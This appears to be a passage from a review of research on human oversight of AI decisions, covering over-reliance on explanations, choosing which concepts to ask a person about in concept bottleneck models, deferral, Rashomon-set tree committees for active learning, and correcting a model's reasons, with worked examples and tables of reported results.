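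Vasconcelos and colleagues found support for this account in five studies. Explanations could reduce over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and people used them more when better performance earned more money. Jain and colleagues' results partly fit the account, since quotations from sources helped fact-checkers only until they had some practice.

In the house-price experiments, anyone could quickly verify that the clear model had added up its two terms correctly. The price was still wrong because the model did not include the number of bedrooms. This kind of explanation makes the calculation easier to check without making it easier to tell whether the answer is right.

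The concept studies fit this account less well. A striped chest is easier to verify than "time pressure" in an email, and people did correct more of the wrong concepts on birds, but the significant gain in caught errors came with emails. The results for withheld answers are also hard to explain by easy checking alone, because that design helped people keep their correct answers by making the advice harder to use. This is still consistent with the account, which depends on the effort of checking compared with the effort of accepting the advice, and a designer can change either one.

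### Asking for a judgment first

The best-known way to make acceptance harder is to require people to decide before they see the advice. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which such designs significantly reduced over-reliance, compared with showing a recommendation and explanation at once. However, people disliked these designs, and some take longer. They also don't eliminate over-reliance. All of Bo and colleagues' participants answered first, and those who then saw ordinary advice still over-relied on it more than the others.

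A first judgment may also be less independent than it looks. In a pilot for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the model at work on some apartments, then asked them to estimate the prices of others before seeing its predictions. Those who had seen the weights of the two-feature model gave first estimates closer to its predictions, probably because they had learned the weights. A loan officer who has memorized a scorecard could repeat its mistakes in the same way, so some first judgments should come from people who don't work with the scorecard.

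Buçinca and colleagues looked for a design that people would like better. Their explanations contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made, whereas ordinary explanations list the reasons for the AI's choice. A second model predicted the person's choice, and a language model put the difference into words. In an experiment, 628 people chose suitable exercises for others. Those who saw the contrasts became better at doing the task on their own than those who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Another version asked for the person's own choice first and contrasted it with the AI's. It had similar effects on accuracy and learning, but left people feeling less competent and less in control.

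This benefit does not depend on checking any particular answer, so the claim that explanations help *only* by making answers easier to check is too strong. An overseer who keeps learning can catch errors that no explanation points to. However, Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning, and the loss of skill they worry about can take years to show. They cite accountants whose decline became apparent only when their employer stopped using the software.

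## What is gained by combining selective questions with interpretable models?

Suppose a concept bottleneck model decides whether to refer a patient. It predicts two concepts, A and B, counts each as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and answers yes if

3A + B > 1.5

For one patient, the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.5. The sum is 3 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.6, so the decision is yes. A doctor has time to check one of the two concepts. Uncertainty sampling would pick B because its entropy is 1 bit, compared with 0.88 for A. But the sum is at least 3 if A is present and at most 1 if A is absent. Checking B therefore cannot change the decision, while checking A has a 30 per cent chance of reversing it.

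An opaque model with the same doubts might report 70 per cent confidence in "yes". A deferral rule could then hand the doctor the whole case, but it couldn't identify which detail she should check. With named concepts, the system can ask her about a single detail that matters to the decision. In the earlier comparison, for A, the value of asking is 0.30 minus the penalty for asking if the doctor is always right, and 0.20 minus that penalty if she is wrong one time in ten. For B, the value is always negative because asking carries a penalty without any gain.

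These figures depend on the probabilities being calibrated and on 3A + B being the right rule. If the rule is wrong, correct answers about A and B may still lead to a wrong decision. The software can find the best question without a readable formula, by trying each possible answer and checking whether the output changes, but it needs inputs that a person can recognise. The readable formula helps the doctor see why the system asked about A and judge whether A should count for so much.

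### A score for each question

Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections followed the same order for every image. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduced a rule called CooP that chooses the order separately for each one. It scores every concept the person hasn't yet supplied, asks about the one with the highest score, updates the prediction and repeats until the budget runs out:

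score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability. To measure influence, the software sets the concept to each possible value and averages the resulting outcome probabilities, weighted by how likely each value is. Influence is the distance between that average and the current outcome probability. The software rescales all three parts to run from 0 to 1. The developer tunes the weights α, β and γ on held-out cases.

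If the outcome probability in the A/B example is 1 for yes and 0 for no, A has an influence of 0.30 and B has none. With equal weights, equal costs and no rescaling, the system asks A, which scores 1.18 before costs to B's 1.00. But if A needs a specialist and has a cost of 1.0, while anyone can check B at a cost of 0.1, the scores become 0.18 and 0.90. The system then asks B, the useless question, because its cost is lower. Tuning the weights makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because the score is a sum. CooP also has no rule for stopping when none of the remaining questions is worth its cost.

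The influence measure can miss an important concept because it averages before it measures the change. Suppose a concept has a 0.5 probability of being present. Its presence would raise the probability of "yes" from 0.6 to 0.9, and its absence would lower it to 0.3. The average is still 0.6, so the influence is zero, even though an answer that the concept is absent would reverse the decision.

Chauhan and colleagues tested the cost term on chest X-rays with 13 concepts. After consulting experts, they set a cost of 1 for concepts that are very easy to label, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for very difficult ones. Someone without medical training can often recognise a fracture or a support device, but identifying an enlarged heart takes a nurse or a physician, and some findings need a radiologist.

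The version of CooP that took costs into account outperformed the version that ignored them at the same total cost, and both beat the fixed order. Chauhan and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't state the gain per unit of cost. The gain from five questions of equal cost is also unclear, because they report 5 to 10 per cent over competing methods in the abstract but 20 to 25 per cent over any fixed order in the results section. On knee X-rays, a method based on reinforcement learning was slightly better than CooP after the first few questions.

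The answers in these tests came from the datasets, and no person took part. For the chest X-rays, both the findings used as concepts and the outcome (whether the scan was normal) came from the same radiologists' reports. Perfect answers about the findings would therefore largely determine the outcome by definition.

### Forty-three corrections or twelve

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares six rules for choosing the next concept. The last column shows how many times each rule requires running the second stage of the model, where k is the number of concepts.

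| Rule | Concept it picks | Runs of the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 1 |
| Uncertainty | The one the model is least sure of | 1 |
| Largest error | The one furthest from its true value | 1 |
| Contribution | The one that contributes most to the current outcome scores | 3 |
| Expected change | The one whose answer should change the outcome probabilities most | 2k + 2 |
| Expected certainty | The one whose answer should make the outcome most certain | 2k + 2 |

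The largest-error rule needs the true values, so it can serve only as a benchmark. A correction here means replacing the model's value with the recorded one, whether or not the model was wrong. On the bird photographs, halving the model's error took 43 corrections chosen at random but only 12 chosen by uncertainty.

The extra computing adds little time. With 112 bird concepts, the two most demanding rules run the second stage 226 times, but each run took about 0.03 milliseconds, for a total of about 7 milliseconds. The first stage took another 19 milliseconds. People took about 0.7 seconds to label one concept, so even these rules add only a few per cent to the time of a single answer. However, the expected-change rule tended to start with the concepts that take people longest to label, and a count of questions doesn't include that extra time.

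The saving was smaller when the questions resembled those a person would normally answer. The 112 yes-or-no concepts belong to 28 groups, such as wing colour, and one answer can settle a whole group. When each question covered a group, halving the error took 11 questions chosen at random or 7 chosen by uncertainty. Random choice therefore needed about 1.6 times as many questions, compared with 3.6 times when each question covered a single concept.

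Shin and colleagues also let a batch of images share one budget of corrections, so that difficult images could receive more than easy ones. This generally worked better than giving every image the same number. A hospital could similarly choose which scans to check, and which details to check in each, as a single decision.

No usable rule was best in every setting. On photographs of skin conditions, the expected-change rule did best, but it beat random choice by less than the best rule did on birds. Correcting all 22 concepts still left an error of about 29 per cent, probably because the list of concepts was incomplete. Corrections made the skin results worse when the second stage had learned from predicted concepts instead of true ones. On artificial data with very noisy inputs, choosing concepts by uncertainty lost much of its advantage. Shin and colleagues suspect that when a concept predictor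 is very inaccurate, its uncertainty no longer shows where it is wrong.

### Answers that are not in the picture

Chauhan and colleagues give the example of a bird photographed with closed wings, partly in shadow. With the fixed order, the questions are about its bill shape and wing colour, which the model can already detect. With CooP, they are about the colour under the tail, which is in shadow, and the wing shape, which the pose hides. The model is missing these details, but a person looking at the same photograph can't see them either.

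CooP and the main bird experiments by Shin and colleagues both used Koh and colleagues' version of the data, in which every photograph of a species has the same concept values. The simulated person could therefore answer a question about a hidden tail, and the answer added information about the species that wasn't in the photograph.

Shin and colleagues also tried training and correcting the model with each photograph's own labels. Corrections chosen at random or by uncertainty did not reduce the error, and even with the largest-error rule, the error started to rise after about ten corrections. Noise in the individual labels may explain part of this, but these results still make the drop from 43 questions to 12 a poor forecast of what a real reviewer would achieve.

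People also need a way to answer when they can't see a feature. A common practice is to record an unseen feature as absent, so a black tern with hidden wings is marked "no" for black wings. Shin and colleagues tested this on images where the model had already predicted every concept correctly. Marking unseen features as absent raised the error to more than seven times its original level. A "can't tell" button that leaves the model's estimate in place would avoid this.

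As with whole decisions, asking a person looks more promising when they have information that the model lacks, such as an earlier report on the same patient. People who check photographs online usually have no information beyond the photograph.

### Letting the model hand over a single concept

CooP assumes that the person is always right. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead train the model to predict when the person is likely to do better. They apply the basic deferral loss to every concept as well as to the outcome, and add a cost λ for each question:

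loss = Σ [ 1{model answers} · 1{model is wrong} + 1{person answers} · (λ + 1{person is wrong}) ]

The sum includes all the concepts and the outcome, so the system applies the ordinary deferral rule to each item separately, with λ as the penalty for review.

This loss has a separate term for each concept, but no term reflects how much its concept affects the decision. The A/B example shows why this is a weakness. Suppose the doctor is always right and λ is 0.4. The model's chance of error is 0.5 on B and 0.3 on A, so the system asks about B and keeps its own prediction for A, when the reverse would help. At λ = 0.2 it asks about both, although asking about A alone would help just as much.

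This separation allows Pugnana and colleagues to prove that their surrogate loss, like Mozannar and Sontag's, is consistent. The proof requires the parts of the model to have separate parameters, so what the second stage learns about the outcome can't affect how the first stage chooses its questions. Weighting each concept by its influence might help, but the influence can change from case to case.

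The team used three datasets, and most of the human answers were simulated.

| Dataset | Answers about concepts | Answers about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness (artificial data) | Simulated, with 100%, 80% or 60% accuracy | Simulated, with 100%, 80% or 60% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10H (10,000 everyday images) | Simulated, always right | Real labels from people |
| CUB (birds) | Simulated from annotators' recorded uncertainty | Simulated, always right |

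### Coverage as a third quantity

Pugnana and colleagues add coverage, the share of predictions the model makes itself, to the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and measure coverage for both concepts and outcomes. A system can be both accurate and interpretable if people make enough of the predictions. The table shows this for the artificial data, with a simulated person who is equally accurate on concepts and on the outcome.

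| Person's accuracy | Cost of a question, λ | Outcome accuracy | Outcomes the model decides | Concepts the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 98.0% | 65% | 24% |
| 100% | 0.20 | 88.6% | 95% | 48% |
| 80% | 0 | 84.4% | 90% | 44% |
| 80% | 0.10 | 82.0% | 99% | 80% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 82.6% | 100% | 98% |
| 60% | 0 | 83.0% | 100% | 97% |
| 60% | 0.10 | 82.1% | 100% | 100% |
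| 60% | 0.20 | 82.4% | 100% | 100% |

Without deferral, accuracy was between 81 and 83 per cent. The perfect score in the first row is the person's, because the model answered nothing. With a person who was right 80 per cent of the time, the system handed over more than half of the concepts when deferring carried no penalty, and gained about 2 points, which is about as much as accuracy varied between runs. With a person who was right 60 per cent of the time, it handed over almost none. The system had learned not to rely on a poor reviewer, which CooP could not have done.

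In another run, the simulated person was always right about concepts but only 80 per cent accurate on the outcome. Accuracy at zero cost was 92 per cent, so good answers about concepts can help even when the person is no better than the model at the final decision. This is the usual hope for concept models, since someone who can't name a bird can still describe its wings.

Any comparison with an opaque model should count the questions put to the person. At λ = 0.15, and with a person who always answered correctly, the bottleneck decided 83 per cent of outcomes, while an opaque network that could defer decided 55 per cent with similar accuracy. However, the bottleneck also referred 64 per cent of its concepts to the person. Even with only one concept, that comes to about 0.81 questions per case, compared with 0.45 for the opaque network, and each further concept adds another 0.64. The bottleneck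 therefore saves effort only if a question about a concept is much quicker to answer than one about the outcome. Pugnana and colleagues penalised both kinds of question equally, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

Deferring the outcome is more clearly useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, as with the everyday images, whose 16 concepts can't distinguish a deer from a cat. With no penalty for handing over decisions (λ = 0), the bottleneck that could hand over both concepts and outcomes was right 98.4 per cent of the time, compared with 91.9 per cent if it could hand over only outcomes and 90.7 per cent if it could hand over only concepts. The opaque network with deferral reached 94.7 per cent. When λ rose to 0.5, the bottleneck fell to 82.9 per cent and the opaque network to 87.8 per cent, so without people to make up for the missing concepts, the bottleneck was about five percentage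 points worse.

The option to hand over concepts brought no advantage on the birds, where the simulated answers about concepts contained errors. But Pugnana and colleagues show one promising case, a photograph of a sparrow for which the system handed over five of the 112 concepts. These included the underparts, which grass partly covers, and the back, which is barely visible. Some of the simulated answers were wrong, but the system still identified the right species, which it would have missed without the answers. A reviewer could use such a list to see why the case reached her. Nobody has yet tested whether this makes her more accurate, and one chosen photograph can't show how often it would.

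### A committee of readable trees

An interpretable model can also help choose which cases to label for its own training. *REALITrees* (Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) applies query by committee to sparse decision trees. A committee of trees is usually a random forest, in which each tree is trained on a random resample of the cases and often uses only some of the features. Some of these trees may be poor models, and their disagreements may reflect only this randomness. *REALITrees* instead uses the Rashomon set, whose members all fit the labels nearly as well as the best tree does.

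The method starts with 20 labelled cases. After each new label, it finds the best tree, lists every tree within the margin and asks for the label that divides them most. A tree's vote has a weight that depends on its objective L, the training error plus the penalty for leaves:

weight of a tree = e^(−βL) / sum of e^(−βL) over all trees in the set

Suppose three trees have objectives of 0.16, 0.17 and 0.18, and β is 50. Their weights are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. If only the best tree predicts that a patient is ill, the weighted vote is almost evenly split and the vote entropy is 1.00 bit. If only the worst tree predicts it, the entropy is 0.69. With equal weights, the entropy would be 0.92 in either case.

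The weights seem to have made little difference to the committee. Nguyen and colleagues calculate an effective committee size, which is the number of equally weighted trees that would be just as diverse. On the COMPAS data, this was 103,899 for a set of 103,922 trees, so the weights were nearly equal. Results were similar on the other datasets.

The formula also doesn't reduce the influence of duplicates. If one rule can appear as a thousand slightly different trees, it gets about a thousand votes. An earlier version of the method, published in 2025, kept only trees that made distinct predictions. Nguyen and colleagues now argue against this, on the grounds that the number of good trees supporting a prediction is evidence for it. But that number may also depend on how many ways the same rule can be written.

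A person can read one of these trees but not 100,000 of them, so an interface could show her two of the best trees that disagree about the case in question. She would then see, for example, that one tree relies on a patient's age and the other on a blood test, and she might notice that neither is a good basis for the decision. Nguyen and colleagues did not test such an interface, and all their labels came from datasets.

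### Results on 20 datasets, and where trees lose

Nguyen and colleagues compared the Rashomon committee with random choice, uncertainty sampling and random-forest committees on 20 datasets, in 25 runs each. They measured how many labels each method needed to achieve 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the total improvement in accuracy. In the median case, the Rashomon committee needed less than half as many labels as random choice. Random-forest committees sometimes did very well, but on some datasets they needed more than twice as many labels as random choice. The Rashomon committee's largest reported advantage over random-forest committees was 4.5 percentage points of accuracy, or 3.1 points when the forest also used weights.

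On three of the datasets, the best sparse tree fitted to all the data was no more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. On one of these, a breast-cancer dataset, both scored 91.3 per cent. The ratio of labels needed to reach a given share of the improvement means little for such datasets, because there is hardly any improvement.

The method also took about ten times as long to run as a random-forest committee, with a median of 82 minutes per run on the real datasets compared with 8 for the committee. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an expert's label costs far more than computing time, which is true of a radiologist's reading but less so of a cheap online label.

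Tests on artificial data showed more clearly when the approach fails. Each case had 20 yes-or-no features, and in the simplest version the outcome was "yes" if exactly one of two particular features was present, a rule that a tree can easily express. When a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, the Rashomon committee reached its best accuracy nearly 100 queries before the forests. The researchers suggest that noise helps by enlarging the Rashomon set, which gives the committee more explanations to compare. The advantage disappeared when 45 per cent of the labels were flipped.

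When the outcome depended on a weighted sum of all 20 features, which a short tree can't represent well, every tree committee did worse than random labelling. As in the blood-test example, the model class was wrong for the problem. The Rashomon committee still beat the forests.

In a test with only 100 cases, three relevant features and up to 26 irrelevant ones, the Rashomon committee at first did worse than both the forests and random choice. With so few labels, many of the trees that fit well do so by chance, and the committee uses its queries to choose between false patterns. The random differences between the trees in a forest seem to have reduced the effect of some of these patterns. The Rashomon committee overtook the forests as labels accumulated.

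### Explanations while people label

Annotators normally see only the case they are labelling. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of also showing them the model's reasoning. Participants judged whether a person's income was above a certain level. Some saw only the case that the algorithm had selected, some also saw the model's prediction, and some saw the case, the prediction and how much each feature had contributed to it.

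Explanations helped people match their trust to the model's quality and led them to give richer feedback than just a label. But the explanations also took more mental effort and drew people's judgments towards the model's. People's knowledge of the subject, experience with AI and liking for demanding thought affected how well they received the explanations.

Anchoring does more harm here than in ordinary decision support because active learning selects the cases the model is likely to get wrong. Suppose a doctor mislabels 10 per cent of scans on her own. Suppose also that when she sees a wrong prediction with an explanation, she abandons 20 per cent of the labels she would have got right, and that when she sees a right prediction, she corrects half her mistakes. The figures in the table are based on her errors being independent of the model's.

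| | Ordinary scans | Selected scans |
|---|---|---|
| Model's error rate | 10% | 40% |
| Doctor's errors alone | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Errors added by wrong predictions | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Errors removed by right predictions | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Doctor's errors with the model | 7.3% | 14.2% |

The same explanation that improves her labels on ordinary scans makes them worse on selected ones. The added errors match the model's predictions, so training on them reinforces the mistakes that the queries should have exposed. Showing the explanation only after she has labelled the scan would keep it from influencing her label and still let her comment on the reasoning.

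Seeing only selected cases can also distort annotators' trust in the model. If the model is right on 90 per cent of all scans but only 60 per cent of the selected ones, an annotator who sees only the selected scans may conclude that it is useless. A hospital that wants its annotators to go on to oversee the model should also show them some ordinary cases.

### Correcting the reason as well as the answer

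A model can give the right answer for a bad reason. For example, it might correctly classify a skin lesion as malignant because there is a ruler in the photograph. An ordinary label confirms the answer but doesn't correct the reliance on the ruler. In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) let a person correct the reason too. The system selects a case and shows its prediction with an explanation, and the person can mark parts of the explanation as irrelevant. The software then makes copies of the case in which those parts vary at random while the label stays the same. Training on malignant lesions with a ruler, without one and with random pixels in its place makes the model less likely to rely on the ruler.

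*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a more direct method, which adds a penalty during training:

loss = error on the labels + λ × sensitivity to the parts marked irrelevant

The loss goes up if a small change to the ruler's pixels would change the prediction, even when the prediction is right. One comment about the ruler can provide information that many more labels might not, because if every malignant training case contains a ruler, more labels of the same kind will never separate the ruler from malignancy.

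These methods depend on an explanation that shows what the model really used. With a post-hoc explanation, the person may correct a reason the model never used, or the model may keep relying on the ruler without the explanation showing it. An additive model avoids this problem because its curves are the calculation. The doctors who removed the asthma term from the pneumonia model could therefore be sure that it was gone. Switching to another tree in the Rashomon set is also certain to remove a bad rule, and Nguyen and colleagues cite an extension of Rashomon sets to prototype networks that lets people edit those models in real time.

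Correcting a bottleneck model's concepts usually affects only the case under review. Pugnana and colleagues cite work by Steinmann and colleagues that reuses corrections as training labels, so that a correction for one patient can help the next. Reusing corrections also spreads the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's concept predictions are wrong, and people change them at the rates in Bogani and colleagues' bird study. Out of 1,000 predictions, they would change 33 wrong ones and 45 right ones, so most of the new training labels would be errors. Asking only about the concepts most likely to be wrong would improve that ratio, provided that people can see the right answer.
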